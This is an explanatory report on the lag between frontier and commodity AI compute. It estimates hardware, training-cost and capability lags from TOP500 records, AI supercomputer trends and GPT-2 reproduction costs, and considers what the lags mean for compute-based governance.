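# How long AI capabilities stay out of common reach: the lag between frontier and commodity compute, and what governance can do with it

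## What the lag is and why it has three different lengths

The lag between frontier and commodity compute is the time it takes for computing power, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that people build with it, to spread from the few organisations that can afford it first to small firms, universities and individuals. Frontier compute is the most computing power that any organisation is using at a given date, for one machine or one training run. Commodity compute is what a small firm, a university or an individual can buy or rent at ordinary prices, so measuring it requires specifying a budget.

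The lag matters mostly to people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Many of their proposals apply to a handful of very large developers. Such rules can control a capability only while no one else has it, so it helps to know how long that will be. Two people can give figures for the lag that differ tenfold and both be right, because they are answering different questions.

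### Training a model and running it

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights by running the program on examples and, whenever an output is wrong, adjusting them slightly so that the next will be less wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the main stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

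Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Inference still takes up most of the world's AI computing because so many people run models all day, but anyone who wants a single copy for their own use pays little compared with the developer.

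Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second can complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under four months. A machine a tenth as fast can complete the same run in a little over three years, so limiting the speed of machines is different from limiting the size of training runs.

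Two trends make a given model cheaper to train each year. Price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, rises as manufacturers improve their chips. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and it comes from better model designs and training methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two. An investment *i* buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and those operations yield a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). The functions *f*ₕ and *f*ₐ represent the state of the hardware and of the algorithms, and both improve with time.

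Over time, a fixed level of performance therefore costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a fixed sum of money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets small actors reach the level of performance that large actors had earlier, but by then the performance effect has let the large actors reach a higher level.

"Performance" here means a numerical measure, such as a model's error rate at predicting the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do, such as write working software. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two because performance improves smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear abruptly. Someone who knows when a level of performance will cost $1 million still has to work out which capabilities come with it.

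### Getting a model without training it

Developers release models in two main ways. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface (API), so the developer can monitor and filter what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that "open-weight" is the accurate term, because most developers withhold the training data and training pipeline. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. After release, it can no longer see who is using the weights or for what. Even with the weights, serving or adapting the largest models still takes substantial compute and expertise.

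Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which makes it cheaper to reproduce a capability that somebody else has already developed. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who adapted very capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading ones. Because the method requires a stronger teacher, it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread existing frontier capabilities. It also works on closed models, because training the student requires only the teacher's outputs.

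### Same hardware, same quality, same use

The length of the lag depends on what a small actor is waiting to do. The hardware lag is the wait until it can buy the computing power that the frontier has today. The training-cost lag is the wait until it can train a model as good as a given frontier model. The capability lag is the time from a capability's first appearance in any model to its appearance in a model that the wider group can use, whoever trained it.

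An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A company builds a machine with $1 billion of chips and uses it to train model X, which finds security flaws in business software as well as an expert does. The training run takes up a tenth of the machine's working life, so it costs $100 million. A university laboratory has $1 million. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example assumes that price-performance doubles every two years and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a model like X each year. Eight months after X appears, a rival company with its own large machine publishes the weights of a model that is just as good.

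Under the hardware lag, the laboratory must wait until $1 billion of computing power costs $1 million. This thousandfold fall in price takes ten doublings of price-performance, or 20 years.

Training becomes affordable sooner, for two reasons. First, the laboratory has to pay only for a share of the machine's time rather than the whole machine, so the cost needs to fall only a hundredfold, or about 6.6 halvings. Hardware progress halves the cost every two years and would take 13 years to do this alone. Second, algorithmic progress adds another halving each year, which brings the total to 1.5 halvings a year and shortens the wait to 4.4 years.

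Using such a model takes eight months. The laboratory downloads the rival's weights and rents enough chips to run them.

| | Laboratory with $1 million | Laboratory with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware lag | 20 years | 27 years |
| Training-cost lag | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Capability lag | 8 months | 8 months |

Cutting the budget to a tenth adds years to the waits for hardware and training, but doesn't lengthen the wait for use as long as the smaller budget still covers the running costs. A hobbyist with $2,000 might not be able to cover them, and would then have to wait until someone distilled the model into a version small enough to run on a home computer.

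The training figure of 4.4 years is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that the laboratory has the necessary data and engineers and learns of every algorithmic improvement. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their improvements. If only half of the progress reaches the laboratory, so that the compute it needs halves every two years instead of every year, the lag grows to 6.6 years.

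The capability lag depends on what somebody who has already paid for the training decides to do, or fails to prevent, rather than on a rate of progress. Pilz and colleagues illustrate diffusion with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who reach "Capability X" one after another as costs fall. They first assume that each has only the models it can train itself, then drop that assumption later in the paper and add APIs, released weights and espionage. If the first developer to reach X released its model's weights immediately, the lag would be zero, and a thief who copied the weights could make it nearly zero for one buyer. Even if nobody ever releases, leaks or distils anything, a capable small actor will reach X when the training-cost lag runs out.

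Confusing one lag with another leads to two mistakes. In the example, no university will own such a machine for 20 years, but anyone who concludes that X's capability will stay scarce for that long overestimates the time by a factor of thirty. The opposite mistake is to conclude from the open-weight model's arrival after eight months that small laboratories have caught up with the frontier. They have caught up with one model, but they could not have trained it and cannot train its successor.

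Each of the three lags is the time it takes to reach a fixed level of computing power. By the time the laboratory owns the equivalent of today's $1 billion machine, the largest machine will presumably be far bigger.

### Why governments look at compute at all

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or to influence its development, could in principle watch any of the inputs to a model: data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. They grade each input, and the finished model, on four properties.

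| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are judgements, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. A machine for frontier training is hard to hide because it fills a building that may cover several football fields and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Anyone can use an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a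 good way to count talent. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

The same authors concede that detection has limits. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what it is computing. Learning that requires reports from the owner, which raises privacy and trade-secret problems.

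The last column of the table matters most for the lag. A trained model is a file that people can copy, and a single copy runs on so little hardware that Sastry and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find every computer running one. That is their main reason for wanting some oversight of training, while the activity is still large and visible. Existing law also tends to focus on training. Every compute threshold (an amount of compute above which a rule applies) that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attaches its duties to training rather than inference.

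### What the lag does to rules on a few large actors

Together, these facts put a time limit on the rules. The window is the period when a capability exists only in models that take a frontier machine to train, and only their developers hold the weights. During that period, a government can control the capability by dealing with a few companies. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this a "critical period" and expect it to be short. They write that oversight of large investors addresses the worst risks "at least for a time". Sastry and colleagues, who are more favourable than most to governing through compute, say much the same of their own proposal. Each year, they write, a model of given performance needs less compute, and that compute is cheaper, so the model becomes "somewhat less governable".

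Such rules are still useful, because the performance effect means that large developers should generally reach the next capability first too. The rules therefore keep covering the newest capabilities, even as older ones spread beyond their reach. How much this helps depends on whether the harm is relative or absolute. With software flaws, a defender with a better model than the attacker's can find and repair the flaws first, so a lead at the frontier gives protection. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere may not help much, and what matters is when that dangerous level of capability becomes common. The lag matters in both cases, but in the second it may be nearly all the time available to prepare.

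The argument also assumes that dangerous capabilities appear first in very large training runs, but some will not. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, and a harmful specialised model of that size might never have a meaningful window. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists ways to get more out of a model after the original training run: letting it compute for longer on each question, distilling it, or fine-tuning it (a short extra round of training on chosen data that typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training stage).

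### What an estimate has to state

A figure for "the lag" is of little use on its own to anyone who has to act on it. Others can check an estimate only if it specifies the capability, the group that will get it, the group's budget, the kind of access and the date.

A statement of the lag should first name the capability, because different abilities spread at different speeds. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier on general scores, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds about twice that lag for cybersecurity. The statement also needs a date, because Raschka's figure holds for 3 December 2026 and a single new open or closed release could change it. It should give the group and the budget together, and specify whether the budget is for training a model or only for running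 one.

When describing the lag, people most often leave out the kind of access. The public may get a capability through an API on the day it launches, with the developer monitoring its use and applying filters. Anyone who has the model's weights can use the capability unmonitored. That difference matters for misuse, and months or years may pass between the two kinds of access.

For the invented case, a complete statement of the lag would be that a university laboratory with $1 million can expect to wait about eight months after X appears before it can download a model that finds flaws in business software as well as X does, and run it on rented chips without supervision. If the laboratory has to train the model itself, it can expect to wait four to seven years, depending on how much of the leaders' algorithmic progress reaches it.

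## Measuring the hardware lag, from supercomputers to AI data centres

The hardware lag depends only on how fast machines are and what they cost, so it is the easiest of the three lags to calculate. More than thirty years of supercomputer records are also available to check the method.

The records come from TOP500, a project that has ranked the 500 fastest known supercomputers every June and November since 1993. The ranking is based on a test called Linpack, in which each machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Its score is the number of operations per second it sustains during the test. Scores are given in gigaflop/s (10⁹ operations per second), teraflop/s (10¹²), petaflop/s (10¹⁵) and exaflop/s (10¹⁸).

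### From first place to off the list

According to TOP500, the fastest machine on its first list, in June 1993, was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had 1,024 processors and ran Linpack at 59.7 gigaflop/s. Eight years later, a machine of that speed would have been too slow to make the list. *17th Edition of TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (Strohmaier, Meuer and Dongarra, 2001) gives the speed of the slowest machine as 55.1 gigaflop/s in November 2000 and 67.8 in June 2001.

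The same method measures the lag for later leaders. CP-PACS, a Japanese machine, led the list in November 1996, and seven years later TOP500 recorded an entry level above its speed. Roadrunner became the first machine to reach a petaflop/s in June 2008. Its speed would still have earned it a place ten years later, based on the entry level in TOP500 (2018). China's Tianhe-1A led the list in November 2010, but its speed was too low to qualify by June 2026, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the entry level at 2.66 petaflop/s.

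| Leading machine | Speed and date | Slowest listed machine, later | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s, June 1993 | 67.8 gigaflop/s, June 2001 | 8 years |
| CP-PACS | 368 gigaflop/s, November 1996 | 403 gigaflop/s, November 2003 | 7 years |
| Roadrunner | 1.03 petaflop/s, June 2008 | 0.72 petaflop/s, June 2018 | more than 10 years |
| Tianhe-1A | 2.57 petaflop/s, November 2010 | 2.66 petaflop/s, June 2026 | about 15 years |

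The times lengthened because the bottom of the list slowed down. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, calculate that the speed of the last-ranked machine grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year after that. More recently, growth has slowed to a factor of only 1.18 a year. The last-ranked machine ran at 0.716 petaflop/s in June 2018, and 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports a speed of 2.857 petaflop/s for November 2026.

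Strohmaier and colleagues attribute the first slowdown to slower growth in the size of the machines. The number of processor chips in a new supercomputer rose by 29% a year before 2008 and by only 7% a year afterwards, while the speed of each chip kept rising by 45% a year. Strohmaier later gave a more physical explanation, reported in The Next Platform (2019), that Dennard scaling had ended, meaning that smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power. The two accounts are compatible, because adding chips becomes expensive once each new generation stops saving power.

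Either way, growth on the list comes both from cheaper computing and from owners buying more of it. An estimate of the lag has to separate the two, because a small buyer benefits only from cheaper computing. Falling to rank 500 also doesn't make a machine a commodity, since it is still a supercomputer.

### The formula

Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget that pays for computing power *A* today. If price-performance improves by a factor *g* each year, the same budget will pay for *A* × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The buyer catches up with today's frontier, *F*, when *A* × *g*ᵗ = *F*. Solving for *t* gives the hardware lag:

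lag = ln(frontier compute / affordable compute) / ln(yearly gain in price-performance)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any other base gives the same answer.

The formula can be checked against the CM-5, which ranked first on the June 1993 list and was about 141 times as fast as the slowest machine, which ran at 0.42 gigaflop/s. The performance of the last-ranked machine grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, and this rate replaces price-performance in the formula. The formula gives a lag of ln(141) / ln(1.91) = 7.7 years, and the actual lag was between seven and a half and eight years. This tests the arithmetic more than the formula's ability to forecast, because Strohmaier and colleagues calculated the growth rate afterwards from the same lists.

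The formula gives a very different result for the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen. LineShine runs at 2.198 exaflop/s, 769 times the November 2026 entry level. If the entry level keeps growing by 18% a year, LineShine will remain fast enough for the list for about 40 years.

Because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio, an error in the ratio changes the lag relatively little. If a buyer's budget pays for a millionth of the frontier and price-performance rises by a factor of 1.37 a year, the lag is 13.8 / 0.315, or about 44 years. If the frontier is really twice as large, the lag is 46 years. An error in the yearly gain matters much more, so that is the input to check most carefully. At 1.26 the same buyer waits 60 years, and at 1.58 only 30.

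### When a laptop catches up

In 2001 the TOP500's compilers, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, remarked in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* that many laptops of the day would have made the 1993 list. Laptops thus took about eight years to reach the speed of the slowest supercomputer on that list.

The CM-5 was 141 times faster than that. According to the same article, processors on the list had been getting faster by a factor of 1.40 a year, while Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, implied a factor of 1.58. A laptop would need another 11 years to match the CM-5 at the higher rate, or 15 at the lower. It would therefore catch up between 2012 and 2016, or perhaps a little earlier, since many laptops in 2001 were already faster than the speed used as the starting point. The CM-5's speed was too slow for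 the list after eight years and took roughly twenty to reach a laptop.

Small buyers could get supercomputing power before it reached the laptop by wiring ordinary processors together. Dongarra and colleagues describe how research groups, small businesses and even high schools could build or buy these clusters. Two self-made clusters, at Sandia National Laboratories and at a university computing centre in Illinois, ranked 29th and 34th on the November list (TOP500, 2001). Supercomputers and desktops could then use much the same chips, so the mass market for personal computers helped pay for progress in both.

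Laptop processors have improved more slowly since. Tom's Hardware's *Intel mobile CPUs have achieved up to 95x performance uplift* reports tests of 15 Intel laptop processors spanning 18 years, starting with a 2008 model. The newest was up to 95 times as fast as the oldest, and only in some tasks. That is an improvement of at most 1.29 times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 27 years, compared with 15 at the old Moore's law rate. For AI, though, a home computer's graphics card is more relevant, and its speed should be measured differently.

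### Comparing like with like

The ratio of two machines' speeds is meaningful only if both were measured with the same test. TOP500 publishes results for two tests besides Linpack, and the machines' ranking differs between tests.

| Machine | Linpack (64-bit) | HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | HPCG (memory and network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 petaflop/s | 7,920 petaflop/s | 22.0 petaflop/s |
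| El Capitan, US | 1,809 petaflop/s | 16,700 petaflop/s | 17.4 petaflop/s |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 petaflop/s | 2,000 petaflop/s | 16.0 petaflop/s |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 135 petaflop/s | 3,300 petaflop/s | 3.8 petaflop/s |

Linpack uses 64 bits to store each number, which scientific simulations often need. AI training can use much less precise numbers, of 16 or even 8 bits, and AI chips have special circuits that process these far faster. HPL-MxP does most of its work in low precision and then corrects the result to 64-bit accuracy, so it gives a better indication of a machine's speed for AI. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese technology company SoftBank, on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this to LineShine's use of ordinary processors without low-precision accelerators.

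Manufacturers of AI chips usually advertise the low-precision speed. Dividing El Capitan's Linpack score by a graphics card's advertised speed therefore usually compares 64-bit operations with much less demanding ones. If El Capitan's own gain from mixed precision is a guide, the resulting ratio is about nine times too small. At a gain of a factor of 1.37 a year, this error shortens the estimated lag by seven years.

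Advertised speeds are also peak speeds, which assume that every circuit is busy all the time. Khan, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, compared peak with measured Linpack speed for 10,709 machines and found that the average machine reached 67% of its peak. Japan's K computer reached 93%, while the American machine Aurora reaches 51%. Real applications run slower than Linpack. Strohmaier and colleagues found that winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific programs on supercomputers, ran on average at half the Linpack speed of that year's leading machine. As a rough rule, a good application runs at a third of peak speed. This doesn't distort the lag if both machines are compared at peak speed, but comparing one machine's application speed with another's peak shifts the lag by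 three or four years.

HPCG, the third test, depends heavily on how quickly a machine can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors. El Capitan runs HPCG at about 1% of its Linpack speed. It is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9% faster on HPCG. Khan and colleagues warn that supercomputing centres find it easier to argue for more operations per second than for better memory or networks, even though the extra operations may be wasted without them.

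AI training is closer to Linpack than to HPCG, since most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, but the chips still have to hold the model in memory and exchange results at every step. A thousand graphics cards in a thousand homes have the same peak speed as a thousand in one hall, but they would train a large model far more slowly over home internet connections. Adding up scattered hardware therefore gives an upper limit on what small actors can do.

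### The frontier moves to AI data centres

The TOP500 list no longer shows where the frontier is. In June 2007 turnover was so fast that the last system on the list would have ranked 216th six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2007). In November 2026 just 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever. 翁 cites the list's organisers, who say that growth has moved to "AI factories", data centres that companies build to train and run AI models. Owners of such machines have little reason to spend time on Linpack, the list's benchmark, and most of the machines are not listed. *Green HPC* (2024) describes the list as fairly exhaustive at first but less so over the past decade, chiefly because it lacks most systems of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Microsoft's Eagle, at number seven, is one of the few exceptions.

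The entry level has grown slowly partly because chips now improve more slowly, and partly because buyers who would once have added machines to the list now build data centres that are not on it. The 40-year figure for LineShine therefore describes the list fairly but overstates the slowdown in computing as a whole.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a better record of the present frontier, with data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. In this dataset, computing performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs each doubled every year. The leading machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

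Computing power doubled every nine months, or grew 2.52 times a year, while cost doubled each year. Each dollar therefore bought 2.52 / 2 = 1.26 times as much computing power as a year earlier, so price-performance doubled every three years. At that rate, the university laboratory in the earlier example would wait 30 years rather than 20 to match the $1 billion machine.

The rate of 1.26 is the quotient of two fitted trends, so an error in either trend affects it. It is also based on what the largest buyers paid for whole machines, including the network between the chips. Prices may move differently for someone buying a single graphics card, which needs no such network. The estimates below therefore use both 1.26 and the more optimistic 1.37.

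As AI supercomputers have grown, their ownership has shifted from the public sector to companies. Epoch AI's summary, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, reports that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the same dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from 60% to 20%. The workshop version of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that this shift may limit academic researchers' access. In the era of the CM-5 and Roadrunner, the leading machines were in government laboratories and scientists could apply for time on them, whereas companies that own frontier machines have no such duty to share them.

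### What different buyers can afford

Applying the formula to December 2026 requires an estimate of frontier performance. Colossus is 21 months old by this measure. If performance has kept doubling every nine months, the largest machine is now five times as powerful, equivalent to about one million of Colossus's chips, most of which are from Nvidia's Hopper generation. This extrapolation is not implausible. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has installed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the best-known Hopper chip, so the largest machine would account for about 7% of the total.

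According to the same source, Colossus cost $35,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the other hardware. With price-performance rising by 26% a year, one chip's computing power would cost about $23,000 in December 2026, and the whole frontier machine about $23 billion.

The TOP500 list still provides examples from universities and national centres. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, and JUPITER Booster, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, both use Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. TOP500 counts 204 cores per chip, so the listed core counts imply 64 chips for Toulouse and about 23,500 for Jülich.

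| Buyer | Hopper chips | Cost at $23,000 each | Frontier is larger by a factor of | Lag at 1.26 a year | Lag at 1.37 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with one data-centre chip | 1 | $23,000 | 1,000,000 | 60 years | 44 years |
| Small firm with one server | 8 | $190,000 | 125,000 | 51 years | 37 years |
| University cluster (KAIROS) | 64 | $1.5 million | 16,000 | 42 years | 31 years |
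| National machine (JUPITER Booster) | 23,500 | $550 million | 43 | 16 years | 12 years |

The costs value the computing power at the trend price, so the owners may have paid more or less. Few individuals would spend $23,000 on a chip. For someone whose home graphics card does a fifth as much work, the lag at an improvement rate of 1.26 times a year grows by seven years, to 67. This figure is more useful as a measure of how far apart the buyers are than as a literal forecast, because it assumes that chips will keep improving at the same rate into the 2090s.

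A small firm is more likely to rent chips than to buy them, which shortens the lag. Suppose a cloud company spreads the price of a chip over four years and charges double to cover power, staff and profit. The $190,000 that buys eight chips outright would then rent about 190 for one month. During that month, the frontier is only about 5,000 times larger than the firm's machine, and the lag at 1.26 falls from 51 years to 37. Renting helps anyone who needs a large machine briefly, such as for a single training run, but does little for someone who needs one all year.

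National machines need the opposite correction, because no single user gets a whole machine. Public programmes such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) give researchers a share of computing time. A project with 1% of JUPITER's time has the equivalent of 235 chips on average. Its lag is 36 years, which is closer to the Toulouse cluster's lag than to the 16 years for JUPITER as a whole. An estimate for "academics" should therefore state the allocation per project as well as the size of the national machine.

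At the top of the range, the lag depends on whether the frontier means one machine or everything a company owns. Epoch AI estimates, as 翁 reports, that five American hyperscalers had about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total is 15 million H100 equivalents, they average about two million each, or twice the largest single machine. Using the whole fleet therefore adds three years to every lag in the 1.26 column. The single machine is the better choice for most questions about training, because a company's fleet also has to serve its customers.

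### Why the lag is growing

All these figures describe the wait for the frontier of December 2026. Anyone who repeats the calculation a year later, with the same budget, will get a longer wait if the frontier has grown faster than price-performance in the meantime. Let *G* be the yearly growth of frontier compute. The ratio inside the logarithm then grows by a factor of *G* / *g* each year, and the lag lengthens by

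ln(*G*) / ln(*g*) − 1 years per year.

With *G* = 2.52 and *g* = 1.26, the lag grows by three years every year. A buyer with $23,000 faced a 55-year wait for the frontier of March 2025 and faces a 60-year wait for the frontier of December 2026. If *g* were 1.37 and *G* stayed the same, the lag would still grow by almost two years every year.

In the supercomputer era the gap was much steadier. Dongarra and colleagues found in 2001 that the machine at rank 500 was doubling in speed every year, while the other positions they tracked grew by a factor of about 1.8. The bottom of the list was keeping up with the top, which is why the CM-5 and CP-PACS both lasted seven or eight years. A buyer with a fixed budget was already falling behind, but slowly, by about nine months a year if the yearly improvement in processors, a factor of 1.40, approximates the improvement in price-performance at the time.

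The lag can be measured backwards, as the time since the frontier was at a given buyer's current level, or forwards, as the time until that buyer reaches today's frontier. The backward lag depends on how fast the frontier grows, and the forward lag on how fast the buyer improves. A buyer with one Hopper chip, a millionth of the frontier, is ln(1,000,000) / ln(2.52) = 15 years behind if the trend since 2019 extends that far back, but the wait for today's frontier is 60 years. The two measures nearly agree when the frontier and the buyer improve at similar rates, so for much of the supercomputer era people could use one for the other. Today they differ by a factor of four, and using the backward lag to predict when small buyers will reach today's frontier would give a date decades too early.

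The lag is now growing because frontier spending is growing. If a large and a small buyer pay the same price for each operation, the ratio of computing power in the formula equals the ratio of their budgets. Hardware budgets at the frontier have doubled every year, and at a price-performance gain of 1.26 a year, each doubling adds three years to the lag for a buyer with a fixed budget. Spending may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI calculates that if the trend continues, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power, thirty times as much as Colossus. If companies stop increasing their spending before then, that buyer's lag will stop growing, but it will not shrink until small buyers spend more or chips improve faster.

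## Measuring how fast an old training run becomes affordable

The training-cost lag is shorter than the hardware lag because a small developer pays for one training run instead of a whole machine, and because algorithmic progress adds to the savings from cheaper chips. It is also harder to estimate because algorithmic methods, unlike chips, have no prices.

The formula extends the one for the hardware lag to include algorithmic progress:

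years = ln(original cost / budget) / ln(price-performance gain × algorithmic gain)

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, and the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 3 a year. The two gains multiply, so the cost falls by a factor of 1.37 × 3 = 4.11 a year. A budget of $1 million is a hundredth of the original cost, so the run comes within that budget after ln(100) / ln(4.11) = 4.61 / 1.41, or about 3.3 years. A budget of $10,000 is enough after about 6.5 years.

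Using the lower hardware rate of 1.26 lengthens these waits only to 3.5 and 6.9 years. The rate of algorithmic gain affects them far more, and nobody knows it well. Serious estimates range from about 1.6 to 60 times a year, so the wait for the $1 million run could be anywhere from one to six years.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate behind the factor of 3. They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and worked out how well a model's size, training data and date together predict its score. They started from a scaling law, a formula that fits the results of many training runs:

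*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's error at predicting the next word, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text it trained on. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model is, and the other letters are fitted constants.

Ho and colleagues accounted for a model's date by multiplying *N* by *e*ⁿᵗ and *D* by *e*ᵈᵗ, where *t* is years since a reference date. A newer model therefore counts as a larger one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a fixed score halves every ln(2) / (*n* + *d*) years. The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

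The method has trouble separating the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms, because developers were increasing compute and improving algorithms at the same time, and several combinations of the two fit the same rise in scores. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho revisited the estimate and conceded a further objection, raised by Parker Whitfill. The fit wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the confidence interval around the factor of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64.

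The fit also counts better training data as better algorithms. It covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or teach it to reason step by step.

The number is least reliable for long extrapolations. Taken at face value, it implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues point out that their data doesn't show a gain of even 10,000 times. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods let a very small model match a very large one. The $10,000 case above relies on something similar, because cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 8 over 6.5 years, and the remaining factor of 1,300 has to come from better algorithms.

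Two other estimates are close to the factor of 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving with a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The figure from *The Price of Progress* gives only limited support, because it measures the cost of running a model at a given level, which can fall without training getting any cheaper.

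### Checking the formula against real models

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is the best test because people have since reproduced it publicly and reported what they spent. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says the original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's program llm.c reproduced the full model for $672 in July 2024 (Best of AI, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)*, 2024). A later project, nanochat, took 12 hours at about $24 an hour to surpass GPT-2 in October 2025 (Willison, *nanochat*), and only three hours by January 2026.

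| Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 |
| llm.c, July 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 | about $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | about $73 |

The cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. With annual gains of 1.37 and 3, the formula predicts that this fall would take only 4.5 years, which is 2.5 years too short. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.37 per year, everything else contributed about 1.8. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the fall to better chips, software, algorithms and data together, and expects the cost to keep falling. In March 2026, switching to another dataset cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

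The fall was also far from steady. Between July 2024 and January 2026, training time on the same kind of machine dropped eightfold, much faster than the trend. Some of that was real progress, but some came from people putting in more effort, because llm.c was not yet well tuned. A record like this shows only what someone has demonstrated, so the same run may have been possible for less money earlier.

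GPT-3, from 2020, is harder to check because its first imitators were large companies. Meta built OPT-175B, a model of the same size, within two years, but it could have afforded the run from the beginning, so the date is weak evidence of how the cost changed. A comparison at equal compute is more useful. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI estimates how much more compute the older GPT models would have needed to reach that score, and from this derives an algorithmic gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

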